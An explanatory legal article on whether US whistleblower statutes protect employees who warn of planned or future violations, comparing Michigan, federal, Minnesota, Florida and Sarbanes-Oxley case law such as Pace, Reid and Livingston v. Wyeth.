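# Whistleblower protection for warnings of legal violations that have not yet happened

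## What counts as a warning about a violation that has not yet happened?

Whistleblower protection laws forbid employers to punish employees who report wrongdoing. In the United States, they are exceptions to "at-will" employment, the general rule that an employer may dismiss a worker at any time and for almost any reason unless a contract or statute forbids it. Congress and state legislatures wrote these exceptions separately for different industries and kinds of wrongdoing, and their wording varies considerably. Many protect reports of "a violation" of law.

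Employees often learn of wrongdoing before it happens, such as when a manager announces a plan to break the law or the firm can meet an approaching deadline only by cheating. An employee who speaks up then may still prevent the harm, but has no violation to report yet. Whether the employer may lawfully fire the employee for the warning depends on the statute, and courts in different states have reached opposite conclusions.

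### The parts of a retaliation claim

An employee who sues for retaliation must prove three things, each by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that it is more likely true than not. The Administrative Review Board, which decides whistleblower appeals within the US Department of Labor, set them out in *Sylvester v. Parexel International LLC* (2011) for claims under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a 2002 federal law against corporate fraud. First, the employee engaged in protected activity, which is a report, objection or refusal that the law forbids an employer to punish. Second, the employer took some unfavourable action, such as dismissal, demotion, suspension or harassment. Third, the protected activity was a "contributing factor" in that action.

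The causal link normally requires that someone on the employer's side knew or suspected what the employee had done. In a case against CVS Pharmacy that the U.S. Department of Labor summarises, the only person who had arguably affected the employee's job was a human resources adviser. She declared that she had not heard of any protected activity before the decision to dismiss the employee, who had no evidence to contradict her.

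In *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court considered how strong the link between whistleblowing and dismissal must be. Trevor Murray, a research strategist at the bank UBS, told a supervisor that two leaders of a trading desk were pressing him to skew reports that securities rules required him to write independently. UBS fired him soon afterwards. The justices held unanimously that Murray had to prove his whistleblowing contributed to his dismissal, but did not have to prove "retaliatory intent", by which they meant something like animus.

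After the Supreme Court sent the case back, the Second Circuit's *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC* (2025) made the test for a contributing factor stricter. The trial judge had told the jury that a contributing factor is one that "tended to affect in any way" the decision, and the jury had found for Murray, who was awarded $903,300. The appeals court threw out the verdict, over one judge's dissent, because a report must help cause the dismissal. If a report only leads a company to consult a lawyer about the risk of a lawsuit before firing the whistleblower, it has affected how the dismissal came about without helping to cause it. Several other federal appeals courts have used the looser wording. The Supreme Court declined to take up the disagreement in November 2025, according to SCOTUSblog's *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC* (2025).

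An employee who proves all three elements can still lose if the employer shows by clear and convincing evidence, a heavier burden than the employee's, that it would have taken the same action anyway. The U.S. Supreme Court framed this as a comparison with an otherwise identical employee who had engaged in no protected activity. Congress borrowed these burdens of proof from an aviation statute, AIR21, whose text appears in *Wendell H. Ford Aviation Investment and Reform Act for the 21st Century* from OSHA, the Labor Department agency that first investigates these complaints.

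None of this helps an employee whose warning is not protected activity. The claim fails at the first element, and the employer could openly admit that it fired the employee for the warning without being liable under that statute. So disputes over early warnings are nearly always about what counts as protected activity.

### Reasonable belief

Sarbanes-Oxley protects employees who provide information about conduct they "reasonably believe[]" constitutes a violation of the listed laws, even if the belief is mistaken. Other whistleblower statutes use a similar test. The employee must actually hold the belief (the subjective part), and a reasonable person with the same training, experience and knowledge of the facts must be able to hold it too (the objective part). A court may therefore expect more of a lawyer than of an employee with little schooling.

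The facts alleged in *Sylvester* show how broadly this can apply. Theresa Neuschafer, a nurse at Parexel, a company that tests drugs for their manufacturers, noticed that the charts of four trial subjects lacked the times of certain cognitive tests. A colleague responded by writing in the current time. Neuschafer and a manager, Kathy Sylvester, reported the entries as false clinical data, and Parexel later dismissed them both. An administrative law judge rejected their claims, partly because they had not pointed to an actual violation of the fraud laws, but the Administrative Review Board reversed that decision.

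The two women could have misunderstood what happened to the charts, which would be a mistake of fact. Or they could have been right about the charts but wrong to think that false trial data amounted to a fraud that Sarbanes-Oxley covers, which would be a mistake of law. The Board's rule excuses either mistake if it is reasonable, but it does not excuse a lie. In *Walker v. U.S. Department of Labor*, an airline employee accused three supervisors on a company hotline and later signed a letter admitting that the accusations were false. A federal appeals court agreed that the call was not protected activity.

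A statute can protect whistleblowers who make mistakes without protecting those who warn of future violations, and it can do the reverse. Someone who warns on Wednesday that the firm will break the law on Friday may be right about both the facts and the law, and she knows that nothing has happened yet. A rule that forgives mistakes does not help her, because she has not made one. She needs a rule that covers future conduct.

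Michigan's whistleblower statute covers reports of "a violation or a suspected violation", so an employee need not prove that anyone broke the law. But in *Pace v. Edel-Harrelson* (2016), the Michigan Supreme Court held that a "suspected violation" must be one that has occurred or is occurring. Barbara Pace had reported a colleague's plan to buy a stove with grant money belonging to the domestic violence charity where they worked. Because she had reported only a plan, her report was not protected, and the court did not decide whether it had led to her dismissal. It sent the case back for a lower court to consider her separate claim that the dismissal violated public policy.

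In *Gessner v. Southern Company*, decided in May 2026, the Florida Supreme Court interpreted a statute that protects employees who object to an employer's practice that "is in violation of" a law. The majority read "is" to mean that the practice must be of a kind the law forbids, whether or not it has happened yet. Their example was a worker whose supervisor fires him on the spot for refusing to dump barrels of hazardous waste in a waterway. The statute protects him even if nobody ever dumps the waste. But it does not protect him if the barrels held only water, even if he sincerely believed they held hazardous waste.

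The Florida position is the less secure of the two. Gessner's case involved only completed conduct, and Chief Justice Muñiz declined to join the majority opinion for that reason. He doubted that conduct that has not yet happened can always count as an "activity, policy, or practice of the employer".

Under Sarbanes-Oxley the Board excuses both failings, provided the employee reasonably believes that the coming violation is likely.

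### Six stages of wrongdoing

Wrongdoing usually develops gradually, and someone can warn about it at any point. Suppose a firm that makes pressure valves must file a safety report with its regulator on Friday. Some of the valves have failed their tests. The law requires the report to include every result, and filing a false report is an offence.

1. An idea discussed: on Monday a manager wonders aloud, in a meeting, what would happen if the report left out the failures. Nobody takes it up.
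2. An intention stated: on Tuesday the manager tells the engineer who ran the tests that the failures are not going in.
3. An instruction given: on Wednesday the manager orders her to change the failures to passes.
4. Preparation or attempt: on Thursday, after she refuses, a colleague alters the results. The manager tries to submit the report a day early, and the regulator's website rejects the file.
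5. Conduct under way: on Friday morning the website accepts the report section by section. The first false section has gone through and the rest is still uploading.
6. Conduct completed: by noon the regulator has the whole false report.

On Monday there was not yet even a planned violation. On Tuesday and Wednesday there was a planned violation, meaning someone intended unlawful conduct but had not begun it. At 11 a.m. on Friday there was an ongoing violation, meaning conduct that was breaking the law and had not ended. By noon there was a completed violation, meaning conduct that had already broken the law. Even Michigan's statute covers ongoing and completed violations.

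Thursday's conduct is harder to classify. The firm has not yet filed anything false, but the failed submission may already be a criminal attempt, and the manager and the colleague may have formed a conspiracy. Lawyers call these preparatory offences because they are complete before the intended harm occurs. An engineer who warns on Thursday night about Friday's report may unknowingly be reporting a crime that has already been committed.

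The stages describe how far the conduct has progressed, not how soon the violation will happen or how probable it is. A violation is imminent if it is expected very soon. It is likely if its probability meets a legal threshold, whenever it may occur. If the manager had announced in January that December's report would be false, the violation would be planned but not imminent. If the firm had left failed tests out of its last eight reports, another false report might already be likely on Monday, before anyone had stated an intention.

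### Late reports, mistaken reports and forecasts of harm

Many whistleblower statutes contain the words "about to", which usually refer to a report the employee is about to make, not to a violation that is about to happen. AIR21, in the text that OSHA publishes, protects an employee who "is about to provide (with any knowledge of the employer)" information about a violation. The violation may have happened long before the employee goes to the authorities.

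A good example is *Occhione v. PSA Airlines*, described in the U.S. Department of Labor's *Decisions of the Administrative Review Board* (2014). Occhione was a first officer who had to pass a "check ride", a test in a flight simulator, to become a captain. He failed, and told both the examiner and the airline's director of flight standards that he was going to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). He later complained to the FAA that the airline's tests had departed from its standards. PSA dismissed him after he had failed four check rides in all.

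An administrative law judge thought Occhione's first remarks were too vague to be protected because he had not named any safety violation. The Board disagreed. Protection depended on whether he reasonably believed, when he spoke, that the check ride had broken an FAA standard, and he did not have to explain that belief to his employer. The check ride was already over by then, and only the report was still to come.

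The National Law Review's *Do Whistleblower Protection Laws Prohibit Retaliation Against an Employee* (2020) cites earlier rulings that agree with this decision, including one from 1994. The railway statute, quoted in OSHA's *Federal Railroad Safety Act (FRSA)*, goes further by covering acts "perceived by the employer to have been done or about to be done". A railway that fires a worker because it thinks he is going to report a violation can be liable even if he had no such plan.

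*Pace* shows most clearly that when an employee reports and when the violation happens are separate questions. Michigan's statute protects an employee who "reports or is about to report" a violation, but the Michigan Supreme Court held that it does not cover reports of a planned one. It therefore helps the valve engineer in Michigan to say on the following Monday that she will call the regulator about the false report, but not to say on Wednesday that she will call about Friday's plan.

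A mistaken report of a past violation can also look like a report of a future one, because in both cases no violation has occurred when the employee speaks. Suppose the manager changes his mind and files the true results on Friday, and the engineer, unaware of this, tells the regulator on Monday that the firm filed false ones. Her report is mistaken, but it is about a past event. A reasonable-belief test covers her, and so do the words "suspected violation".

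Pace's own case came close to this. She testified that by the time she went to the charity's director, she believed her colleague had already bought the stove. A later internal investigation found no wrongdoing. If she had reported a purchase, that would probably have counted as reporting a suspected violation, which Michigan protects even when the suspicion is mistaken. But the court found no sign that she had passed on anything more than the conversation about the plan, and the justices held that a belief she kept to herself was irrelevant. Awkwardly, an accurate report of a plan therefore gets less protection than an honest but mistaken report that the plan has already been carried out.

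An employee may also warn of harm that breaks no law. Clint Gessner, the employee in the Florida case, was a welder mechanic at a power plant. He had objected to repairs on hydrogen lines while the turbines were running, a build-up of coal dust and the use of wooden blocks to stop furnace fans. Any of these might hurt someone, but the Florida Supreme Court ruled against him because he had shown only that he raised safety concerns, not that any of the practices was by definition a violation of a law. Some statutes include a danger provision, which protects reports of serious danger to the public whether or not a law is broken.

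A prediction counts as a warning of a future violation when a rule forbids the predicted event. In *Douglas v. SkyWest*, a pilot declared himself and his crew unfit for a 4:00 am flight. The airline argued that their fatigue was "not actual but only projected", and that AIR21 does not protect a prediction. The judge rejected this argument and the Board affirmed, according to The Employment Law Group's *ARB rules that pilot engaged in protected conduct*. The pilot genuinely and reasonably believed that he would break air safety regulations if he flew. If no regulation had governed flying while tired, his prediction would have been only a warning of danger.

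## Does a law that protects reports of "a violation" cover a planned one?

Neither Michigan's whistleblower statute nor the federal Whistleblower Protection Act, which covers employees of the US government, specifies when a violation must take place. In *Pace*, the Michigan Supreme Court concluded from this omission that the state statute does not protect a report of a planned violation. Nine years earlier, a federal appeals court had drawn the opposite conclusion from a similar omission in the federal act.

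### A stove and a contract

Barbara Pace reported a plan by Christy Long, the charity's operations manager. According to Pace, Long wanted the stove for her daughter and implied that Pace should record the purchase under a client's name. Long denied that they ever discussed it. Pace told two supervisors, who did nothing, and then went to the executive director in December 2011 or early January 2012. The charity dismissed Pace on 18 January, saying she had intimidated a co-worker.

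A trial judge threw out Pace's claim, but Michigan's Court of Appeals revived it in 2015. That court thought it was enough for an employee to report a reasonable, good-faith belief that someone was actively planning a violation. The Michigan Supreme Court reversed in February 2016, in a short unsigned opinion based on the written briefs. Six justices agreed and the seventh took no part. They ruled against Pace "as a matter of law", so stronger evidence that Long planned to make the purchase would not have helped her.

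The federal case began in 2004, when Robena Reid, an economist at the Federal Transit Administration, went on temporary assignment to its budget office. The budget director asked her to draft the paperwork for an accounting project. By Reid's account, the director told her to write it to justify giving a large business a "sole-source" contract, meaning one awarded without competition. Reid told three of her superiors that this would break federal purchasing rules on open competition and on awards to small, disadvantaged firms. The agency never went ahead with the contract. Reid alleged that one of the three then retaliated against her, and her complaints included losing permission to work from home.

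Federal employees take such claims to the Merit Systems Protection Board, an agency that hears their appeals. An administrative judge dismissed Reid's case without a hearing, partly on the ground that she could not reasonably have believed she was disclosing a violation, since the contract was never awarded. The full Board let that decision stand. In *Reid v. Merit Systems Protection Board*, Judge Lourie (2007), writing for three judges of the Federal Circuit, reversed it and held that a reasonable belief that a violation is imminent was enough to bring the case within the Act. The ruling came at an early stage, so Reid still had to prove what she alleged.

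### The dictionary meaning of "violation"

Michigan's Act does not define "violation", so the Michigan Supreme Court used a dictionary definition: "the act of violating: the state of being violated". The justices concluded from this that a violation is something that has already happened or is happening now.

The conclusion does not follow from the definition, because a dictionary can define what kind of event a violation is without specifying when it happens. A wedding is a ceremony whether it took place last year or will take place in June. The justices themselves described what Pace reported as "a suspected future violation", which would make no sense if a violation had to exist already.

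The requirement that an employee "report" a violation supports the Michigan result better than the dictionary does. In ordinary speech, someone who reports a fire means that one has already started. The justices did not develop this argument, and it isn't decisive, since people also report threats and plots. But it explains why their reading sounds natural even though the dictionary doesn't establish it.

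The federal Act instead protects the disclosure of information that an employee "reasonably believes evidences" a violation of a law, rule or regulation. An order to rig a contract is evidence that somebody is about to rig one, so this wording covers a plan more easily than "reports" does. A lawyer could use that difference to reconcile the two cases. Lourie, however, relied on the breadth of the language Congress had used, not on the word "evidences", and a Michigan judge could have said much the same about "a violation or a suspected violation of a law".

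### "Suspected" as a word about certainty

The justices read "suspected" in "suspected violation" as describing how sure the employee is, not when the violation happens, even though the phrase might seem to fit Pace's situation exactly.

This is the most convincing part of the opinion. A doctor who writes "suspected fracture" means that the bone may already be broken, not that the patient is likely to break it later. The rest of the statutory sentence supports this reading because it withdraws protection when the employee "knows that the report is false", which also concerns truth and knowledge.

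But this argument helps the employer only in part. If "suspected" has nothing to do with time, it neither includes nor excludes future violations, so whether the law covers them still depends on the meaning of "violation."

In *Reid* the equivalent words were "reasonably believes". The government argued that Reid could not have reasonably believed there was a violation because the conduct never occurred. That argument judges her belief by what happened afterwards. When Reid spoke, she had (on her account) an instruction from the budget director and no reason to think the agency would drop the idea. Lourie accepted that an employee can have a reasonable belief about something that has not happened yet.

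### What silence implies

The Michigan justices observed that their Act has no language indicating that it includes "future, planned, or anticipated acts", and the employee lost. In the Federal Circuit, Lourie observed that the federal Act has no language excluding such acts. He refused to adopt what he called a "cramped reading" without any, and the government lost. The courts differed on which side had to point to explicit wording in the statute.

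The text doesn't settle whether legislators needed to include planned violations explicitly or exclude them explicitly. People who regard whistleblower laws as narrow exceptions to an employer's freedom to dismiss will expect legislators to spell out each extension, while people who think of them mainly as a way to expose wrongdoing will expect legislators to spell out each exclusion. Lourie supported his reading with the purpose of the Act, since a government gains more from preventing an illegal act than from cleaning up after it. The Michigan justices supported theirs by looking at Minnesota's law.

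### Minnesota before and after 2013

Minnesota's statute once protected employees who reported "a violation or suspected violation" of law, nearly the same wording as Michigan's. John Grundtner, the University of Minnesota's head architect, relied on the Minnesota statute after a dispute over a student centre in Crookston. The university had rejected the only bid for the building, which was far over budget. In autumn 2003 Grundtner learned that his superior, Michael Perkins, had decided to invite new bids and then negotiate with the lowest bidder. Grundtner objected that this was illegal, and the university later conceded that it would have been.

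He repeated the objection at a meeting on 5 November. The next day Perkins took away his responsibility for managing projects, and in March 2004 told him that his job was being eliminated. The university never used the procurement method.

In *Grundtner vs. University of Minnesota* (2007), Judge Randall held that Grundtner had reported only a suggestion of improper conduct, which the university later did not carry out. He relied on two earlier cases. In *Michaelson* (1991), a 3M employee had given his supervisor legal analysis of proposed business decisions, and the Minnesota Court of Appeals held that he had not reported any conduct. In *Petroskey* (1994), a federal judge wrote that the state's statute "speaks to conduct which has already transpired". Randall added that Grundtner would have lost anyway, because before he complained, the university had already been planning the reorganisation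 that removed him.

*Grundtner* and *Reid*, both from 2007, are hard to reconcile. In each case, an employee objected to an unlawful way of awarding a contract and the employer dropped the idea. But Reid alleged that a superior had instructed her to prepare the unlawful award, whereas nobody had asked Grundtner to sign anything. Reid also only had to make a plausible allegation, while Grundtner's case had reached the stage at which judges examine the evidence. Still, what Randall wrote about conduct that never took place would have defeated Reid's claim too.

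He described Grundtner as an adviser whose advice the university had taken. But if a warning loses protection because the employer later abandons the plan, an employee is, oddly, worse off for having prevented a violation. Employees cannot know when they speak whether the employer will listen.

Minnesota's legislators changed the wording six years later. The lower house passed the bill by 79 votes to 52 on 7 May 2013 and accepted the Senate's amendments later that month, according to the Minnesota Legislature's *HF 542* (2013). The governor signed it on 24 May. The amended section applies to employers generally, although the act's title in the Minnesota Legislature's *Laws of Minnesota for 2013 Ch. 83* (2013) refers only to protection for state employees. Both *Michaelson* and *Petroskey* involved private employers.

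The amended section covers anyone who in good faith reports "a violation, suspected violation, or planned violation". That wording remains in the Minnesota Legislature's *Disclosure of Information by Employees* (2025), after further amendments in 2023 and 2025. The bill also defined a "report" to include communications about planned violations by the employer or a third party, according to *Minnesota Legislature Modifies Whistleblower Statute*, which the law firm Littler wrote for its clients. Grundtner's complaint could have relied on the word "planned", though that doesn't settle how broadly the word applies.

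In *Pace*, the Michigan justices called *Grundtner* persuasive and noted that Minnesota amended its law after that decision. They seem to have meant that legislators who want to protect warnings about planned violations add the word "planned", as Minnesota's legislators did, and that Michigan's had not done so.

This argument is weaker than it looks. Michigan passed its Act in 1980, so its drafters could not have considered and rejected Minnesota's 2013 wording. Legislators also amend statutes to correct judges who have misread them, and the new text looks the same whether they are changing the law or restoring it. The law firm Nichols Kaster, which welcomed the Minnesota bill on behalf of workers, described it in *Governor Dayton Signs Bill Into Law Extending More Protection To Workers* (2013) as reversing the trend of several years of court decisions.

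*Pace* also goes further than *Randall*, the case it borrowed from. *Randall*'s holding concerned an employer that considered breaking the law and decided against it. The Michigan justices asked only whether a violation existed when the employee made her report. Under their rule, Pace would have lost even if Long had bought the stove the following week.

### Only what the employee reported counts

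The Court of Appeals had ruled for Pace partly because she believed, when she spoke to the director, that Long had already bought the stove. The Michigan Supreme Court disregarded that unspoken belief. The Act protects an employee who "reports or is about to report" a violation, so her claim depended on what she told her employer, and she had described only her "incident" with Long.

The rule is partly sensible, because an employer can only investigate what it hears, and if protection depended on employees' private beliefs, they could improve their reports afterwards in testimony. But it is demanding for someone who is not thinking about litigation. An employee who says "Christy told me she's going to buy a stove with the grant" may well assume that the director will check whether Long has already bought it. To be protected in Michigan, the employee would also have needed to say she thought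 Long had already done so.

The federal aviation statute requires less, as *Occhione*, the pilot's case, showed. The Merit Systems Protection Board takes a middle position on whether a federal employee must name the law at issue. In *Mason v. Department of Homeland Security* (2011), it confirmed that the employee need not do so when the words and circumstances clearly point to one.

### How close the violation must be under *Reid*

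Lourie wrote that "any mere thought, suggestion, or discussion" of a possibly illegal act would not justify a whistleblower complaint. He added that discussing options is normal in any organisation and may prevent a violation. However, an instruction to break the law can support a claim even if nobody carries it out. Whether a discussion has become an instruction depends on the facts of each case.

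He drew on *Ward v. Department of the Army* (1995), in which the Merit Systems Protection Board had accepted warnings about potential wrongdoing if it was "real and immediate". The Board reasoned that if protection began only after the violation, an employee would have to either speak up without protection or keep quiet and risk sharing the blame.

If the valve firm described earlier were a federal agency, a complaint about Monday would probably fail, because the manager is only discussing the idea when he wonders aloud about leaving out the failed tests. Wednesday's order to change the results is about as clear a case for protection as *Reid* allows, because it is an instruction to do something unlawful within two days. Tuesday is harder to classify because the manager has announced what he will do but has not told anyone to do it. Lourie's contrast between discussion and instruction does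 not cover someone who states a firm intention, which is what Pace said Long had done.

Grundtner's case is similar. Randall treated the plan for the Crookston building as one of several courses under discussion. But the follow-up report Grundtner received described a decision by Perkins, the person in charge, and a judge applying *Reid* could have regarded that decision as real enough, even without an order.

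The other half of the test is timing. "Immediate" and "imminent" both suggest that a firm plan to break the law in eleven months would not qualify, however certain it was. Yet Lourie did not say when the agency was due to award the contract, and Reid was still drafting the paperwork. Either Lourie assumed the award was close or he was not applying the requirement strictly. His opinion therefore gives later judges little guidance on how soon a violation must be expected to occur.

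*Mason* is sometimes relevant to early warnings, but it concerns uncertainty about whether a violation occurred. David Mason, a financial specialist at the Transportation Security Administration, reported that a colleague had spent $251.87 on office supplies when only $13.20 remained in the quarter's allocation. He called this a "possible" violation of the Anti-Deficiency Act, which forbids officials to spend more than the amount available. An administrative judge held that the law did not protect his report because he had used the word "possible". The Merit Systems Protection Board disagreed, holding that qualifying terms such as "potential" and "possible" do not by themselves prevent a claim.

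The purchase was over by the time Mason spoke, so the Board did not need to consider how soon a violation must follow the warning. It cited *Ward* only on the separate subject of false travel claims. Under *Mason*, someone giving an early warning can word it tentatively, saying that her agency "may" be about to break the law, as long as an outsider who knew the facts available to her could reasonably reach that conclusion. She still has to show that the danger was real and near.

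### Michigan's lower courts after *Pace*

When the Michigan Supreme Court sent the case back, Pace still had her claim that the dismissal violated public policy. Michigan judges recognise such claims where a dismissal conflicts with a policy that legislators or courts have already established. The Court of Appeals rejected hers in April 2016 because she had cited only the whistleblower Act as the source of the policy, and the Supreme Court had just held that the Act protects reports of existing violations. Pace might have pointed to the law against embezzlement, since the charity did not dispute that the purchase would have broken it.

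Six years later, two of the three Michigan Court of Appeals judges in *Wilk v The State Bank* (2022) avoided applying *Pace*. Matthew Wilk was a commercial lender entitled to 10% of the fees on certain government-backed loans. Demand for those loans rose sharply in spring 2020 because of pandemic relief. According to Wilk, the bank's board approved a cut in his share to 5% after the quarter ended, for months he had already worked. His lawyer wrote to the bank threatening to report a breach of the state's wage law. The bank paid him the full 10% on 29 July and fired him two days later.

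The bank argued that it had underpaid nobody, so Wilk had complained only about a plan. The majority replied that he had alleged that the directors had made a decision and told staff about it, and that the accounting had already begun as a result. This was "a specific and concrete act in furtherance of" the illegal plan, whereas Pace had offered no evidence that anyone had acted on Long's stated intention. At that stage of the case, the judges also had to assume that Wilk's allegations were true.

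Judge Markey (2022) dissented in *Wilk v The State Bank*. The wage law requires employers to pay what they owe when it falls due. She wrote that the bank could not have violated it before payday, and on payday the bank paid in full. She left it to the legislature to decide whether the Act should protect someone in Wilk's position.

Markey's reading of *Pace* is better. The Supreme Court required a violation that had occurred or was under way, and approving an underpayment is not the same as underpaying. The majority quoted the phrase "an act or conduct that has actually occurred" and found an act, but that act was only a step towards a violation. Its test resembles the law of conspiracy, where a step towards a crime can itself matter, though nobody in *Wilk* suggested that the step was already an offence. The opinion is unpublished, so later panels do not have to follow it. Still, the majority's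 approach has clear practical appeal. The Michigan Court of Appeals noted Wilk's allegation that the bank reversed the cut only because his lawyer had objected.

### The Michigan Supreme Court in 2025

Two decisions in 2025 make *Pace* look less secure, although neither overruled it. The first was the Michigan Supreme Court's *Stefanski v Saginaw County 911 Communications Center Authority*. James Stefanski, an emergency dispatcher, complained that a supervisor had been grossly negligent in recording a call as "shots fired" when the caller believed that someone had been shot. That code did not trigger an ambulance dispatch, and the victim died. Gross negligence comes from common law, which judges develop case by case, and lower courts had held that the Act covered only written law.

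Six of the seven justices disagreed. They reasoned that the Act refers to "a law" without limiting the word, so excluding the common law would impose a barrier "not found in the statute". They also relied on a rule that judges should read the Act liberally in favour of employees, which they had applied since at least 1998. The justices in *Pace* had not mentioned that rule and had cited another, that when a statute's words are clear, judges have nothing to interpret.

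It is hard to defend the reasoning in both cases. *Stefanski* applied the Act more broadly because its text contained no restriction, while *Pace* limited the Act because its text contained no extension. Dictionaries do list the common law as one meaning of "law", and none defines "violation" to include a plan, which could justify the different results. But the definition quoted in *Pace* doesn't exclude a future violation either.

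*Stefanski* also undermines the comparison with Minnesota. Minnesota's 2013 amendment added both "common law" and "planned violation" to its statute. If those additions showed that Michigan's unamended Act lacked the same meanings, Stefanski should have lost for the same reason as Pace. The majority did not discuss *Pace*. Only two of the justices who decided *Pace* were still on the court, and they took opposite sides in *Stefanski*. Justice Zahra, who dissented, thought the surrounding words about regulations and rules confined the Act to written law.

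The court left open whether gross negligence breaks "a" particular law. In August 2025, the Court of Appeals held that it does, according to the State Bar of Michigan's *e-Journal Summary* (2025).

The second decision created a new route to protection outside the Act for some early warnings. Jennifer Janetsky, an assistant prosecutor, discovered that her supervisor had agreed to a plea deal recommending probation for a sexual offence. She believed that state law forbade probation for that offence, and persuaded the office to withdraw the recommendation. She said the supervisor's hostility afterwards drove her to resign. The deal was a recommendation to the judge, so the sentence she feared had not yet been imposed when she discovered the deal.

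Justice Kimberly Thomas (2025), in *Janetsky v County of Saginaw*, held that an employee can sue over a dismissal that punishes her for trying to prevent or remedy a violation of law. Four other justices joined her, Zahra dissented and one did not take part, according to the State Bar of Michigan. The employee must produce evidence of three things:

1. The law "was or would have been violated".
2. She reasonably and in good faith believed that she was preventing or remedying a violation.
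3. What she did about it was the basis for the employer's action against her.

The words "would have been" cover planned violations, which the Act does not. But the first requirement is stricter than the Act in another respect, because a reasonable mistake about the law is not enough. Thomas considered a more forgiving test based on reasonable belief alone, which courts in California and several other states use, but declined to adopt it. So in Michigan, an employee who reports a past violation under the Act can be wrong about whether it happened, while one who tries to stop a future violation can now sue under *Janetsky* only if she can show that it would have been a violation.

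Pace would have a better chance under this test than she had in 2016. Losing under the Act would help her, since Michigan judges allow a public-policy claim only where the Act does not apply. But she would have to show that Long would have bought the stove, and Long denied planning to. Thomas also did not decide whether telling a superior about a plan counts as trying to prevent it. Janetsky had done more by drafting the motion that undid the deal. The court sent Janetsky's case back to the trial judge to apply the new test.

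### How other states divide

Among the states, Florida contrasts most clearly with Michigan. The *Gessner* majority's approach would have changed the result in *Pace*, because buying a stove for a relative with grant money is the kind of act the law forbids, whether or not anyone has done it.

Florida's verb, "object", also makes this reading easier. People object to things before they happen at least as often as afterwards, while a report is usually about something that has already happened. A statute that protects only those who "report" a violation therefore makes the Michigan result easier to justify. This difference in verbs would explain the division better than any dictionary definition of "violation", although Chief Justice Muñiz's doubts in *Gessner* show that "object" does not settle the question either.

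In *Green v. Ralee Engineering Co.* (1998), which Thomas cited in *Janetsky*, the California Supreme Court held that an employee dismissed for reporting "reasonably based suspicions" of illegal activity need not prove an actual violation. Michigan's legislators settled the same question with the word "suspected". A California employee whose suspicion turns out to be wrong can rely on *Green*, but one who reports a violation before it happens needs a further argument, because a suspicion can concern what a firm has done or what it is about to do. Thomas also cited an Illinois decision about people with reason to believe that "crimes have been committed". She cited it on how sure an employee must be, so it would be a mistake to treat it as a ruling on timing, even though the past tense sounds like *Pace*.

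## How likely must corporate fraud be before a warning about it is protected?

Section 806 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees of publicly traded companies who report "any conduct which the employee reasonably believes constitutes a violation" of certain laws. These are the federal laws against mail, wire, bank and securities fraud, the rules of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and any other federal law on fraud against shareholders. The employee may tell a supervisor, a federal agency or Congress.

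Corporate fraud often takes the form of a false statement scheduled for release, such as one in an annual report or at a product launch. The people who prepare the statement may know weeks in advance that it will be false. Section 806 clearly protects them if they speak up the day after publication. Federal judges disagree about whether it protects them if they speak up before publication, partly because the statute uses the present-tense verb "constitutes."

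### A late training programme

Mark Livingston managed staff training at a plant in Sanford, North Carolina, where the drug company Wyeth made vaccine components. In 2000, after the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had seized products from two other Wyeth plants, the company accepted a consent decree, a settlement that a court can enforce. It later promised the FDA to have a new training system in place by 30 September 2002 and scheduled an internal check for 29 July.

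On 10 July Livingston wrote to managers that several departments needed more time, and that claiming otherwise would give false information to outside auditors, including the FDA. By his account, the site director, Bruce Kaylos, then threatened to fire him and implied that he should hide the gaps from the internal auditor. Around 29 July Livingston complained to Wyeth's compliance office, which closed its file in October without acting against anyone. By then the September deadline had passed, and Wyeth considered it met. In December Livingston threatened to have the police remove the head of human resources from a team holiday party. Wyeth dismissed him six days later.

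In the Fourth Circuit's *Livingston v. Wyeth Inc* (2008), two of the three judges ruled for Wyeth without a trial. They held that section 806 requires a reasonable belief about "an existing violation", because Congress wrote "constitutes" rather than "will constitute". This matched the approach in one of the court's earlier discrimination cases, which covered violations that have happened or are in progress, but not one that might happen "upon some future contingency".

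Read strictly, the present tense of "constitutes" would exclude a fraud that ended last year as well as one that has not happened yet. The majority did not read it that way, so grammar alone does not explain why the word can cover past fraud but not future fraud. The verb can also describe a kind of conduct, as the Florida Supreme Court said of "is" in *Gessner*. In that sense, publishing false accounts constitutes fraud whether the company did it in March or will do it in May.

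Most of the opinion, though, concerned how many things had to go wrong before Livingston's fear came true. The majority described a "chain of speculation" in which the plant missed the September date, Wyeth failed to produce an acceptable "legacy plan" (its name for a timetable for closing gaps after a deadline), and Wyeth then lied to the FDA about the result.

If Livingston had thought each of those three steps 70% likely, given the ones before it, the chance of all three would be only about 34% (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). Nobody in the case used numbers, but the calculation shows why a forecast can be improbable even when each step in it is plausible.

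Livingston's complaint cited the federal law against false statements to government agencies, but section 806 does not list that law, so reporting a lie to the FDA would not have been enough to protect him. He had to connect the training records to a fraud on shareholders. The majority saw no sign that Wyeth intended to mislead shareholders. They also thought that training gaps at one of more than two dozen plants would hardly matter to investors in a company with revenue of over $14 billion, and they read the consent decree as not covering Sanford.

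The judges also relied on the fact that none of Livingston's fears "ever materialized". This is the weakest part of their reasoning, because they judged his belief by hindsight, as the government had tried to do in *Reid*.

The trial judge had ruled against Livingston even under a more generous test, whether Wyeth "appeared to be ready to commit wrongdoing", so the present-tense rule probably did not change the result. The judge also found that Wyeth would have dismissed him over the party anyway, and the appeals court did not need to review that finding.

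### The dissent in *Livingston*

In *Livingston v. Wyeth, Inc.*, Judge Michael agreed that a violation depending on "some future contingency" is too remote, but he read that phrase narrowly. He pointed out that the same discrimination case allows a claim by an employee who reasonably believes that a violation "was taking shape", that "a plan was in motion", or that a violation was "likely to occur". In his view, a claim would fail only if the employee's belief rested entirely on unsupported conjecture.

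Those phrases mean different things. A plan can be in motion but likely to fail, and a violation can be likely even if nobody plans it, for example when a firm is too disorganised to comply with the law. Michael would have accepted either.

He also read the evidence very differently from his colleagues, who he thought had accepted Wyeth's version where the evidence conflicted. At this stage of a lawsuit, judges must accept the employee's version. An outside auditor had listed 35 training deficiencies at Sanford in November 2000. The plant had then moved its internal deadline from November 2001 to February, April, July and September. Department directors had refused to take part. Company documents indicated that the consent decree did apply to Sanford, and its terms forbade any change to the timetable without the FDA's written approval. In his view, a legacy plan could not help Wyeth's case,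 because by adopting one on 30 September the company admitted that it had missed the deadline.

If that is right, the first two steps in the chain were close to certain. If each had a 95% chance of happening and the chance of a lie was 80%, the probability of a false statement to the FDA was about 72%. The judges disagreed mainly about how likely each step was, and only secondarily about the meaning of "constitutes".

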